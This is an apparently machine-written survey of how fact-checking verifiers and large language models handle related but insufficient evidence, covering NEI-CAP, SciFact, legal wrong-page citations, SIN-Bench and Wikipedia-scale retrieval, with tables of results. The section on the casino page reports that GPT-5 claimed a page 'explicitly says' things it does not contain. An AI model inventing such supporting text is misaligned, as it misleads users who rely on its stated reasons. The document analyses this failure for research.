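Training on BM25 near misses gives the most even results, but none of them are good. Part of the reason is that the verifier also answers NEI when the evidence does settle the claim. Its score on placeholders is 0.725. If it recognised all 61 of them, its NEI precision must have been about 0.57, which means it also labelled roughly 46 of the 116 SUPPORT and REFUTE pairs NEI. (If it missed some placeholders, the number is lower.)

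### Missing text as a shortcut

The main result of the NEI-CAP paper is the fall from 1.000 to 0.000 after placeholder training. Qiu and colleagues ran DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT (a version of BERT trained on scientific articles) with five seeds each. In all 15 runs, the verifier recognised every placeholder example but none of the BM25 or cited examples.

Shared words do not seem to explain why the near misses fooled these verifiers. Placeholder-trained DeBERTa also scored 0.000 on random irrelevant text, which has an average coverage of only 0.09, and a verifier that took high overlap as a sign of support would have had no reason to accept that text. In training, every NEI example had a two-token marker as its evidence, while the SUPPORT and REFUTE examples had real passages, so the verifier only had to learn whether there was any text to read. DeBERTa scored 0.947 on position-biased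 evidence, which averages 22 tokens, and this suggests that it treated very short text like the marker.

Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, found the same shortcut in an ordinary use of SciFact. Kumar gave the models the annotated rationales as evidence. NEI claims have no rationale, so all 243 NEI training examples had an empty evidence field. Four fine-tuned models, three of them small language models, reached a perfect NEI-F1 on SciFact's test claims. On HealthVer, a set of health claims whose NEI examples come with relevant but inconclusive passages, their NEI-F1 was between 0.003 and 0.275. BioLinkBERT scored lowest, answering NEI for one of the 727 NEI examples, SUPPORT for 647 and REFUTE for 79. GPT-4o, which Kumar prompted but did not train, scored 0.631.

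The field is empty because of how Kumar prepared the data. SciFact includes cited abstracts that don't settle the claim, and their text could have filled the field. HealthVer also differs from SciFact in its claims and style of evidence. Kumar argues that these differences can't explain the failure, since models trained on an equal number of HealthVer examples did much better on SciFact, with an NEI-F1 of 0.467 to 0.743. That argument is weak because recognising an empty field is an easier test. NEI-CAP provides more convincing evidence, because it produced the same failure without changing the claims.

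Qiu and colleagues also ran small checks on two other datasets. For FEVER they used only simple classifiers that give each word a weight. After placeholder training, the classifier that read both claim and evidence scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both BM25 and random text. After BM25 training, it reached only 0.373 on BM25 near misses. Such a classifier can barely compare a claim with its evidence, so the result is weak evidence about modern verifiers.

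In HoVer, the insufficient evidence lacked one of the facts that the claim needs. A placeholder-trained verifier recognised none of these examples as insufficient, labelling 43% SUPPORT and 57% REFUTE. After training on evidence with a missing fact, it recognised 76% and labelled 10% SUPPORT. These percentages are approximate because HoVer's labels are merged and the evidence was unchecked, but they show that a verifier that never answers NEI does not necessarily favour SUPPORT.

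### Random text as a better test of overlap

We can learn more about overlap from the verifier trained on random irrelevant text. Random passages differ from the SUPPORT and REFUTE evidence much more in coverage (0.09 against 0.67) than in length, so they were easier to tell apart by overlap than by length. The next table sorts the five tests by coverage.

| NEI text in the test | Coverage | Average tokens | NEI-F1 after training on random text |
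|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0.005 | 2 | 0.995 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.09 | 182 | 0.995 |
| Position-biased | 0.17 | 22 | 0.992 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.43 | 212 | 0.294 |
| BM25 near-miss | 0.54 | 225 | 0.445 |

Recall fell more than the F1 scores did. An NEI-F1 of 0.995 means the verifier almost never labelled a SUPPORT or REFUTE pair NEI. Those pairs are the same in every test, so its NEI precision must stay close to 1. With a precision of 1, recall is F1 / (2 − F1). The verifier therefore correctly labelled nearly all the random passages NEI, but only about 29% of the BM25 near misses and 17% of the cited passages.

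This is roughly what one would expect from a verifier that had learned an overlap threshold between 0.17 and 0.43. But such a verifier should do better on cited passages than on BM25 near misses, which have higher coverage. The trained verifier did worse on the cited passages, so something other than shared words must have mattered too. In SciFact, the SUPPORT and REFUTE evidence comes from cited abstracts, so cited passages that neither support nor refute a claim may resemble that evidence in subject and style as well as vocabulary. The cited set could also contain more mislabelled examples than the BM25 set, but the published error rate combines the two sets and so can't show whether it does.

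The verifier probably learned to recognise unrelated text, using shared words as one of several signs. Thorne and colleagues saw a similar effect in FEVER in 2018, when training on random sentences lowered recall for the "not enough info" (NEI) label on search results.

Using overlap directly as a cue can also raise scores on tests derived from SciFact. In an earlier pilot reported in *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) removed or replaced SciFact evidence to make sufficient and insufficient versions of the evidence for each claim. A classifier that used only overlap scored 41% higher than their trained model on macro F1, and one that used only length scored 21% higher. They kept the pilot only as a warning and moved their main experiments to another dataset. Overlap is also a usable cue in NEI-CAP, which uses different data.

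### Did the verifiers mistake overlap for support?

To rule out mislabelled pairs as the cause, Qiu and colleagues also tested the five DeBERTa verifiers on the 54 hard examples that annotators had confirmed.

| Trained on | NEI recall (95% interval) | False support | False refute | Average probability of SUPPORT | of REFUTE | of NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 near-miss | 0.691 (0.593–0.790) | 0.142 | 0.167 | 0.324 | 0.277 | 0.398 |
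| Cited non-rationale | 0.679 (0.562–0.790) | 0.074 | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.266 | 0.416 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.216 (0.123–0.321) | 0.574 | 0.210 | 0.417 | 0.371 | 0.212 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 (0–0.066) | 0.870 | 0.130 | 0.540 | 0.448 | 0.013 |
| Position-biased | 0.000 (0–0.066) | 0.907 | 0.093 | 0.551 | 0.435 | 0.014 |

Mislabelled examples therefore don't explain the failures. Training on near misses more than triples recall compared with training on random text, and it cuts false support from 57.4% to 14.2%. The improvement comes from small differences in probability, though. The verifier trained on BM25 near misses gave NEI an average probability of 0.398, not far above the 0.333 that each of the three labels would get if all were equally likely.

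Most of the errors after random or placeholder training are false support, but this may not mean that the verifiers treated overlap as support. A verifier that had ruled out NEI and was guessing between the other two labels would also choose SUPPORT more often if SUPPORT was more common in its data. The main test has 76 SUPPORT pairs and 40 REFUTE pairs, so SUPPORT makes up 66% of the pairs with either label. After training on random text, SUPPORT made up 73% of DeBERTa's errors on the 54 examples, 72% of RoBERTa's and 58% of SciBERT's. DeBERTa made only about 42 errors on these examples in a typical run, too few to distinguish 73% from 66%.

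After placeholder training the figures were 87% for DeBERTa and RoBERTa and 57% for SciBERT. The lean in DeBERTa and RoBERTa is too large to put down to the class ratio or to chance. SciBERT, after the same training, chose SUPPORT slightly less often than the class ratio would predict. (After position-biased training it did lean towards SUPPORT, at 84%.)

The class ratio is only a rough guide because Qiu and colleagues also weighted the classes during DeBERTa's training. Such weighting normally makes examples of a rarer label count for more, which would push a verifier that is guessing towards choosing each label equally often.

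The average probabilities suggest that the lean was slight even where it produced a lopsided count. Placeholder-trained DeBERTa labelled 87% of the examples SUPPORT, but its average probabilities were 0.54 for SUPPORT and 0.45 for REFUTE. If it had given each chosen label a probability near 1, the averages would have been close to 0.87 and 0.13. Qiu and colleagues describe these errors as confident, but the verifier was confident only in ruling out NEI, and on average it divided the remaining probability almost evenly between SUPPORT and REFUTE.

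The verifier was not much better at choosing between SUPPORT and REFUTE when the evidence was sufficient. In the placeholder test, it got every NEI pair right and had a macro F1 of 0.684, so its F1 scores for SUPPORT and REFUTE averaged only about 0.53. A verifier that labelled all 116 decided pairs SUPPORT would average 0.40.

Overlap alone might not favour SUPPORT, because an abstract that refutes a claim usually shares its vocabulary too. High overlap in the training data therefore indicates that the evidence settles the claim one way or the other. A verifier that learned this would mistake overlap for sufficiency, and its choice between SUPPORT and REFUTE would depend on something else. Qiu and colleagues do not publish how placeholder-trained DeBERTa's errors on *random* text split between the two labels. A strong lean towards SUPPORT there would show that overlap isn't the cause, since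 random text shares almost no words with the claim.

### Training on near misses and on mixtures

Other researchers had trained verifiers on near misses before NEI-CAP. *SciFact-Open* describes adding "hard" negatives, abstracts that share many words with a claim but that nobody has marked as supporting or refuting it. *MultiVerS* (2021), a verifier that reads whole abstracts, was trained with 20 negatives per claim because its developers found them important for precision on SciFact.

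In their work on +VeriRel, Deng and colleagues trained MultiVerS with 5, 10 or 20 negative abstracts for each piece of real evidence, drawn at random from BM25's top 100. Precision on SciFact rose from 41% to 58% and then 62%, while recall fell from 77% to 73% and stayed there. Nobody checked the negative abstracts, so some may have contained enough evidence to settle the claim. Adding more of them still reduced false verdicts far more than it reduced correct ones.

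Qiu and colleagues then trained DeBERTa with mixtures of NEI text. The easy mixture has placeholders, position-biased text and random text. The hard mixture has BM25 and cited text, and the balanced mixture has all five kinds. All columns except the last show NEI-F1.

| Training mixture | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | BM25 | Cited | Recall on the 54 checked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
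| Easy | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.379 | 0.273 | 0.178 |
| Hard | 0.754 | 0.729 | 0.694 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.770 |
| Balanced | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.915 |

Training on the easy mixture gave slightly worse results on near misses than training on random text alone, so variety doesn't help if none of the text is closely related to the claim.

Surprisingly, the verifier trained on the balanced mixture does better on BM25 and cited text than the one trained on the hard mixture, which contains only those two kinds of evidence. It also labels fewer SUPPORT and REFUTE pairs as NEI. By the same calculation as before, its score on placeholders allows for about 13 such errors out of 116, compared with about 40 for the hard mixture. Easy examples might help a verifier learn what NEI means before it encounters difficult cases. Or the balanced mixture may have helped simply because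 it was larger. Qiu and colleagues say that they combined the single sets but don't give the resulting sizes for DeBERTa, and pooling all five sets would produce more examples than pooling two.

A DeBERTa verifier can also do well when word overlap poorly predicts whether evidence is sufficient. In the main SURE-RAG experiment, Qiu, Han and Huang made 4,026 examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers need facts from several passages. Each example has a question, a proposed answer and, on average, five passages, so the amount of text varies less than in NEI-CAP. Some of the insufficient passage sets lacked one necessary fact, some were closely related to the question but lacked the required relation, and some were irrelevant. DeBERTa, reading all the passages together, reached an F1 of 0.873 on the insufficient label, compared with 0.513 for a classifier that used only overlap.

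The training and test sets came from the same procedure, so this result doesn't show how well the skill would transfer. The SURE-RAG verifier itself, which combines DeBERTa's judgements of single passages, did slightly better on HotpotQA and also beat a prompted GPT-4o there. But on HaluBench, which tests for errors in natural answers, its F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

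### How fine-tuning can damage a prompted model

The encoders had to learn the NEI label from SciFact, but a large language model may already be able to use it. Qiu and colleagues therefore prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned it on different kinds of NEI text. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

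This comparison is better controlled than the one with DeBERTa's mixtures because every training set had the same 343 SUPPORT examples, 194 REFUTE examples and 294 NEI claims. Each NEI claim appeared once, with one kind of text. The results for the fine-tuned versions are averages over five seeds.

| Version of Qwen | NEI-F1, placeholders | NEI-F1, BM25 and cited (average) | Recall on the 54 checked examples | REFUTE-F1 |
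|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuned on placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Fine-tuned on the hard mixture | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Fine-tuned on the balanced mixture | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

With only a prompt, Qwen correctly labelled 52 of the 54 near misses NEI, so it did not generally treat related text as sufficient evidence. Part of that recall came from overusing NEI. It gave that label to 45.3% of the main test pairs, but the correct share was 34.5%. It gave REFUTE to 9.3%, compared with a correct share of 22.6%.

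Qwen probably didn't rely much on memory. When Qiu and colleagues gave it the claim alone or with evidence shuffled between claims, it answered "not enough information" (NEI) almost every time.

Fine-tuning on placeholders reduced recall on the checked examples from 0.963 to 0.011, or about 3 correct answers in 270 over the five runs, although the REFUTE score rose. The training never rewarded the model for recognizing that a real passage was insufficient, because every real passage was labeled SUPPORT or REFUTE. The model also did badly on the easier tests, averaging about 0.34 on random and position-biased text. Like DeBERTa's failure on random text, this suggests that the model learned a rule about missing evidence rather than one about word overlap.

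After balanced fine-tuning, Qwen recognised 85.6% of the 54 checked near misses, about six fewer examples than with the prompt alone. However, the share of answers it gave each of the three labels was now within half a percentage point of the correct share, and it was much better at recognising refutation.

The balanced mixture did no better than the hard mixture on near misses here, although it had done much better with DeBERTa. The two training sets were the same size this time, which supports the suspicion that a larger training set had helped DeBERTa. The two models could also respond differently to the same mixture.

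Qiu and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its verdicts depended too much on the order of the labels in the prompt. Reordering the labels changed its NEI-F1 by as much as 0.22, compared with 0.03 for Qwen. The results for language models therefore come from one fairly small model.

### Keeping the document or the claim fixed

A near miss found by search usually comes from a different document than the evidence that settles the claim. In the 114 checked examples, both come from the same document. The fixed-claim test adds the sufficient evidence for each of these claims.

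The ranking of the training sets changes. DeBERTa recognised 66% of the insufficient sentences after BM25 training, the lowest figure of the five. It recognised 90% after placeholder training and 100% after position-biased training, though it had recognised none of the 54 near misses after either.

Length is the likely reason. The same-document sentences are about as short as the position-biased training text and far shorter than the other near misses. A verifier that had learned to label short text NEI would do very well on these sentences without judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

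The other half of the fixed-claim test reveals this. The next table shows the shares of insufficient and sufficient evidence that RoBERTa and SciBERT each labelled correctly.

| Trained on | RoBERTa, insufficient | RoBERTa, sufficient | SciBERT, insufficient | SciBERT, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 near-miss | 0.763 | 0.135 | 0.482 | 0.529 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.833 | 0.108 | 0.731 | 0.399 |
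| Random irrelevant | 0.956 | 0.091 | 0.216 | 0.556 |
| Placeholder | 0.503 | 0.401 | 0.000 | 0.599 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.006 |

After position-biased training, both models labelled all the insufficient sentences correctly but almost none of the sufficient evidence. In one published case, about the cell structures needed to start an immune response, DeBERTa labelled both kinds of evidence NEI and gave the correct label for the sufficient evidence a probability of only 0.001. Yet after the same training, DeBERTa had a perfect NEI-F1 on position-biased text in the main test, so it cannot have answered NEI to any SUPPORT or REFUTE pair there. The sufficient evidence in the fixed-claim test must therefore differ from the main test's in a way that affects the verifier. It probably consists of short rationales instead of longer passages, so a rule that labels short evidence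 NEI would reject it along with the insufficient sentences.

SciBERT with cited training was the best encoder at labelling both members of a pair correctly, doing so for 37% of the claims. RoBERTa never exceeded 14%. Qwen scored 54% with only a prompt, 13% after placeholder fine-tuning and 65% after fine-tuning on either mixture. Qwen may have done better because it did not have to learn from SciFact alone what short evidence means.

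SciBERT is also an exception to the length explanation. After placeholder training it recognised none of the same-document sentences, so it had probably learned to recognise the placeholder rather than short text in general. After random training it recognised only 22% of them, compared with about 95% for DeBERTa and RoBERTa. These sentences have an average coverage of 0.23, well below that of ordinary evidence, so a simple overlap threshold doesn't explain SciBERT's results well either. Models can evidently learn different shortcuts from the same examples.

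### The missing experiment

None of these tests isolates the effect of overlap. Moving from random text to BM25 near misses raises overlap, but it also changes the topic and the kind of document. Using sentences from the same document keeps the document fixed but makes the text much shorter. Measuring how much overlap misleads a verifier would require varying overlap while holding length, source and sufficiency fixed.

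Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, ran a similar test with questions instead of claims. In sets of passages that answer a HotpotQA question, they replaced one necessary passage with another, which kept the number of passages the same. A method passes if it scores the sufficient set higher than the insufficient one, and a tie counts as half a pass. Guessing would give 0.50.

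Word overlap was a strong cue in these pairs. They measured the share of the question's words that each passage contained, with rare words counting for more, and gave each set the score of its lowest-scoring passage. Choosing the set with the higher score gave the right answer 94% of the time. They then kept only the 771 pairs in which the two sets tied on this measure. When asked whether the passages were sufficient, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.764 on all the pairs and 0.709 on the tied ones. A much smaller language model fell from 0.684 to 0.619, and their own method, which combines three small models, fell from 0.853 to 0.776.

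All these scores are still well above 0.50, so the methods weren't relying on this overlap cue alone. Partial reliance on it could explain the lower scores, but the tied pairs may also be harder for other reasons. A classifier that never saw the question could still pick the sufficient set in about 76% of all the pairs, perhaps because the replacement passage fitted badly with the others. Chen and colleagues controlled one cue at a time, and other differences remained.

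A cleaner design would give each claim four pieces of evidence. These invented examples for "The Harlow Bridge was designed by Ada Brandt" all have 16 words:

| | Coverage 1.00 | Coverage 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | "Ada Brandt designed the Harlow Bridge and spoke at the opening of the Mill Road Tunnel." | "Ada Brandt drew the plans for Harlow's only crossing and later opened the Mill Road Tunnel." |
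| Insufficient | "Ada Brandt designed the Mill Road Tunnel and spoke at the opening of the Harlow Bridge." | "Ada Brandt drew the plans for the Mill Road Tunnel and later opened Harlow's only crossing." |

A verifier that relied on word overlap would accept the insufficient sentence more often at a coverage of 1.00 than at 0.60, and would answer NEI to the sufficient sentence more often at 0.60 than at 1.00. A verifier misled by related text for some other reason would accept both insufficient sentences about equally often. A verifier that was only cautious would answer NEI more often in all four cases. Including an equal number of refuted claims would show whether high overlap leads to SUPPORT specifically or to either label other than NEI.

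Researchers could run this test on the verifiers that Qiu and colleagues trained on random text, since those had the most opportunity to learn an overlap rule. The test would take more work than a BM25 search, because people would have to write the sentences and check that each paraphrase kept its meaning. They would also need longer passages, since a verifier trained on abstracts might answer NEI to all four sentences because they are short.

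## How large language models judge related but insufficient evidence

Given only a prompt, Qwen2.5 recognised nearly all the checked near misses in NEI-CAP. Larger and newer models have done much worse on other kinds of near miss.

Early evidence of how large language models handle insufficient text came from question answering. *Sufficient Context* (Joren and colleagues, 2025) sorted retrieved text by whether it was enough to answer a question. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, small models abstained or made mistakes even when the text was sufficient, while large models answered instead of abstaining when it wasn't. A correct answer from memory may be acceptable in question answering, but a claim verifier has to judge the evidence.

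### Real cases, wrong pages

American legal citations are a good source of near-miss evidence. A citation names a case and often the page of the court's opinion that is supposed to support the preceding statement. Changing only the page number gives a passage by the same court about the same dispute that probably doesn't support the statement.

Verma built a test on this idea in 2026, using two collections. CLERC contains opinions written by courts, and BriefMe contains briefs, which lawyers write to persuade a court. Verma kept only the citations offered as direct support for a statement, 2,064 from opinions and 442 from briefs, and altered them in three ways:

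- Another case: a case from an unrelated document replaces the cited one.
- Another case from the same document: the replacement is a case cited a few paragraphs earlier, so it often concerns the same area of law. BriefMe lacks the earlier paragraphs, so these examples exist only for opinions.
- Another page: the case stays the same and only the page number changes.

Each model received the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. It had to answer YES or NO to whether the citation was "on point" and give a reason. NO covers both text that contradicts the statement and text that neither supports nor contradicts it, so a YES to an altered citation is equivalent to wrongly finding support.

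Verma tested 14 configurations of 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows the percentage of altered citations that eight of them rejected.

| Model | Opinions, another case | Opinions, case from same document | Opinions, wrong page | Briefs, wrong page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6 | 73.6 | 38.4 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 77.0 |
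| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 82.7 |

Across all 14 configurations and both collections, the models rejected 93% to 100% of the citations to unrelated cases. They rejected 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In opinions, several of the best models of early 2026 accepted about half or more of the wrong pages.

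Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.1 by 17 points in opinions, but GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning did worse than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted more wrong pages than any other model. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 11 points in opinions and 18 in briefs. Some of the difference between models comes from how readily they reject citations in general. GPT-4o, which caught the most wrong pages in opinions, also rejected about a third of the valid citations there.

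The figures for briefs are less precise because only 145 of BriefMe's case citations gave a page. The 95% interval around each wrong-page figure extends at least 6 points in either direction. Verma suggests that wrong pages were easier to spot in briefs because lawyers make narrower statements than judges do, but did not measure this.

Verma cites a similar result from a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Even agents, which are models that carry out a check in several steps, did worst on wrong page numbers and misrepresented content.

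### The casino page

One of the altered citations comes from a passage about the "bespeaks caution" doctrine in securities law. Under this doctrine, warnings that accompany a forecast can prevent it from being misleading. The passage says the doctrine "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context" and cites page 364 of a 1993 opinion in a lawsuit over Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino.

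Verma changed the page to 371. That page describes how many rivals the casino would face in Atlantic City, where competition was "intense". GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway, explaining that the text "explicitly says" that courts must consider an alleged misrepresentation "within the context in which it was communicated", although page 371 contains no such sentence.

None of the quoted statement's ten content words, which include "caution", "doctrine", "statements" and "context", occurs in the part of page 371 that Verma prints. The passage's coverage of the statement is therefore zero, and BM25 would rank it very low for the statement alone. Lexical overlap in the narrow sense is probably not why GPT-5 accepted the passage.

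Verma attributes these errors to models treating a shared topic as support. Models missed more of the altered citations as the replacement text became more closely related to the original, which supports this explanation. An exception among the easy examples also supports it. Verma's procedure happened to replace *Wesberry v. Sanders*, a case about courts' power to review the boundaries of congressional districts, with *Bartlett v. Strickland*, which concerns districts and the Voting Rights Act. A model accepted this unrelated case, apparently because it also dealt with redistricting.

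Verma also read the explanations GPT-5 gave when it accepted a wrong page. In about two thirds of these errors, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. A lawyer who read such an explanation would have little reason to check the page, which makes this kind of error worse than a YES with no explanation.

Most of the wrong-page examples contain a quotation attributed to the cited case, so it is possible to check whether the quoted words appear on the page. Among the examples with a quotation that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing 92% of the time. This is better evidence that the citations were wrong than that the topic misled the model, because most wrong pages will lack the quotation by design, whether or not a model accepts them. In the other 8%, the quoted words appeared on the substituted page, and GPT-5 may have been right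 to accept it.

Similarly, GPT-5's invented reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdicts, because the example answers in Verma's prompt put the verdict before the reason. The analysis covers only GPT-5, and the other models may have made their mistakes differently.

### The right topic or the right case?

Besides differing in topic, the wrong-page examples differ from the others because the cited case does support the statement, but on another page. A model that recognised the case and remembered the court's decision could answer YES without finding anything relevant in the text it received.

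One of GPT-5's errors may have come partly from memory. The statement was that courts should not require agencies to justify their decisions "in any particular manner", with a citation to page 462 of the Supreme Court's 1943 opinion in *SEC v. Chenery*. Verma replaced that page with page 457. GPT-5 quoted a longer phrase, "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement", and asserted that page 457 contained this exact language. The phrase is actually on page 462, so either the legal passage quoted it in full or GPT-5 knew it from training.

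Opinions often discuss earlier cases to distinguish them (explain why they don't apply) or criticise them. In a smaller experiment, Verma replaced the correct case with one that it distinguished or criticised, so the replacement belonged to the same legal argument but did not support the statement. The models rejected 71% to 100% of the distinguished cases and 68% to 95% of the criticised ones, compared with 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in opinions. This suggests that a shared topic alone is not enough to produce false support.

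These sets have only 33 to 37 examples each, and their statements differ from those in the main test, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the results for cases cited in the same document, which models also rejected most of the time. Related law sometimes misled the models, but the wrong page of the right case misled them much more often. Verma similarly describes one GPT-5 error as checking the case instead of the page.

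Two changes to the test would help separate these explanations. The first is to remove the case's name from the prompt. If models still accepted wrong pages, recognition of the case would be a less likely cause. The second is to use opinions published after a model's training, which would reduce the role of memory.

### Could some of the wrong pages be right?

A court may state the same rule on several pages, so a page chosen by changing a number could still support the statement. To check for this, three legal analysts each labelled 23 citations from each collection, some valid and some altered, without seeing the intended labels. Their answers matched those labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

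If all the disagreements were label errors, and those errors were as common among wrong pages as among the rest, a perfect judge would reject 88% of the wrong pages in opinions. Label errors on that scale could not explain rejection rates of 37% to 61%. But in briefs, a perfect judge would reject 84%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 82.7%, so the best models may have had little room left to improve there.

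The check was small and differed slightly from the models' task. The analysts received the whole opinion, but when a citation gave a page number, the models received only that page. An analyst who found the rule elsewhere in the opinion might have marked a citation to the wrong page as valid. One analyst matched the intended labels for only 70% of the briefs, while the other two matched more than 90%.

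It is also unclear how many wrong pages the analysts read. All three labelled ten citations from each collection. Seven of the ten from opinions had a wrong page, and the analysts agreed on six of those. Verma lists seven of the ten from briefs as cases swapped within the same document, but BriefMe has no examples of that kind.

### Near misses in scientific papers

*SIN-Bench* (2026) tests models on scientific papers that combine text and figures. In one task, the model receives a paper, a question, an answer and a chain of evidence, which pairs figures from the paper with short pieces of text. The model must decide whether the chain is sufficient to support the answer.

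The benchmark's developers compared two sets of 24 insufficient chains. The evidence in the first set was clearly irrelevant. The second set contained what they call near misses, in which the question was sound and the answer was correct, but the evidence was ambiguous or incomplete.

| Model | Irrelevant chains rejected | Near misses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20.8% |
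| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 4.4% |

The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on near misses, rejecting 10 of 24 (41.7%), while random guessing would reject about half. The 95% interval for its rejection rate runs from about 24% to 61%, so 24 examples are too few to rank the models reliably. But the difference in rejection rates between irrelevant chains and near misses is far too large to be due to chance.

The labels are a more serious problem because language models produced them. During the benchmark's construction, a jury of three models scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on question quality, answer correctness and evidence consistency. To pass, a candidate needed majority approval and at least 4 on every score. The near misses were candidates with a good question and a correct answer whose evidence failed this test.

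A chain of evidence could fail the jury and still be sufficient. The evidence score also covered relevance and logical order, so a chain could fail because its parts were in the wrong sequence. A score of 3 out of 5 counted as a vote against the chain, but a juror that gave this score might still answer yes if asked only whether the evidence supported the answer.

The jurors came from a pool of four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were also among the models tested. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a difference between two ways of asking the same model. People audited the benchmark's final examples, but the near misses came from the stage before that audit, and the account of this experiment mentions no human check of them.

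As in Verma's test, the answer was correct and the wider source was likely to support it. The models also had access to the whole paper, so a model could accept an incomplete chain because it had found the missing piece in the paper. That would still be an error, since the task was to judge the chain, but a different error from mistaking resemblance for support.

### From a few dozen passages to all of Wikipedia

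In both of these tests, somebody chose the insufficient text, but Pavlíček and colleagues (November 2026) used a search program to choose it. They tested Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 100 claims from FEVER and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a later set with claims written to be difficult for verifiers.

Each claim went through the same system twice. The system first searched a small store that contained only sentences annotated as evidence for the claims in the test (46 passages for FEVER and 52 for FEVER 2.0). It then searched a full copy of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages of two sentences each. The search combined BM25 with a measure of similarity in meaning, and a re-ranker helped choose at most eight passages for Qwen to read.

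| Claims | Correct with the small store | Correct with all of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, SUPPORT or REFUTE | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| FEVER, NEI | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0, SUPPORT or REFUTE | 44 of 62 | 45 of 62 |
| FEVER 2.0, NEI | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

Changing the store had almost no effect on claims that Wikipedia settles, but NEI recall fell from 75% to 22%. Of the 51 NEI claims that the system got wrong with all of Wikipedia, it labelled 48 SUPPORT or REFUTE, and the other three were technical failures. Pavlíček and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 received each label, so the result shows that Qwen often treated insufficient text as decisive, but not whether it favoured SUPPORT.

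The system changed any SUPPORT or REFUTE verdict to NEI unless Qwen had also marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. In each of the 48 cases, Qwen had therefore labeled at least one passage as supporting or refuting the claim, so the error was not confined to the final label.

Qwen received the complete annotated evidence for 127 of the 128 settled claims with the small stores, but for only 109 with all of Wikipedia. It still gave 101 correct verdicts in both cases. Wikipedia often repeats facts, so Qwen may have found other sufficient passages. It may also have reached correct verdicts from memory or from text that did not justify them.

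The results from the small stores bear more directly on near misses. For 39 of the 65 NEI claims, the store held nothing about the claim's subject, and the system got only one wrong. The other 26 were variants of a claim that did have evidence, so the store held sentences about the same subject. The system got 15 of these wrong, or 58%. In the Harlow example, the store might hold passage B because it supports the claim that Brandt spoke at the opening, and the search would then return it for the claim that Brandt designed the bridge.

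The claims were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and 26 is a small number. But the gap between 3% and 58% is very large, and both groups had the same model, prompt and search method. As in the other tests, the model could reliably leave a claim undecided when the text was about something else.

### Could Wikipedia settle some of these claims?

FEVER's annotators could look beyond the pages they were first shown, but they could not read all 5.4 million pages of Wikipedia before labelling a claim NEI. A search program might therefore find a passage they missed, in which case Qwen's verdict would be right and the label wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check the 48 decided verdicts for this. They say the fall shows less agreement with the labels, which could come from Qwen's mistakes or from wrong labels.

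Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole fall in correct NEI verdicts, from 49 to 14. They could do so only if Wikipedia contained enough evidence to support or refute at least 35 of the 65 claims, or 54%. Thorne and colleagues found wrong labels in fewer than 2% of the FEVER examples they rechecked. Their check was not designed to find overlooked evidence in distant articles, so the true rate could be much higher, but a rate above half is hard to believe.

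In the small stores, related text misled the system on 58% of the 26 variants. At that rate, it would cause about 38 errors on all 65 NEI claims, but the system made 51. The other 13 or so could be on claims that Wikipedia settles. They could also come from chance, or from more convincing near misses, since a larger collection has more passages that resemble a claim.

Different standards of proof may also explain some errors. For example, a model might reasonably reject "Shakira is Canadian" where FEVER's guideline calls for NEI. But Qwen was not consistently more lenient than the annotators. Given a sentence describing a film as science fiction, the annotators concluded that it was not a horror film, but Qwen did not.

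Reading the passages that Qwen received would settle the matter. Pavlíček and colleagues kept them, and there are at most eight for each claim, so an auditor would have fewer than 400 short passages to read for the 48 verdicts.

The result appears to be stable. Rerunning the system changed whether its verdict was right for at most nine claims in either dataset, far fewer than the 35 involved here. Pavlíček and colleagues had used the 193 claims while developing the system, so they also ran it on 714 they had never used. With all of Wikipedia, it was right on 13 of the 72 NEI claims from FEVER (18%) and 54 of the 166 from FEVER 2.0 (33%).

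More searching helped only a little. When Qwen planned its own searches, using about nine model calls per claim instead of one, it was right on 24 and 66 of the same NEI claims, but it got fewer of the settled claims right.

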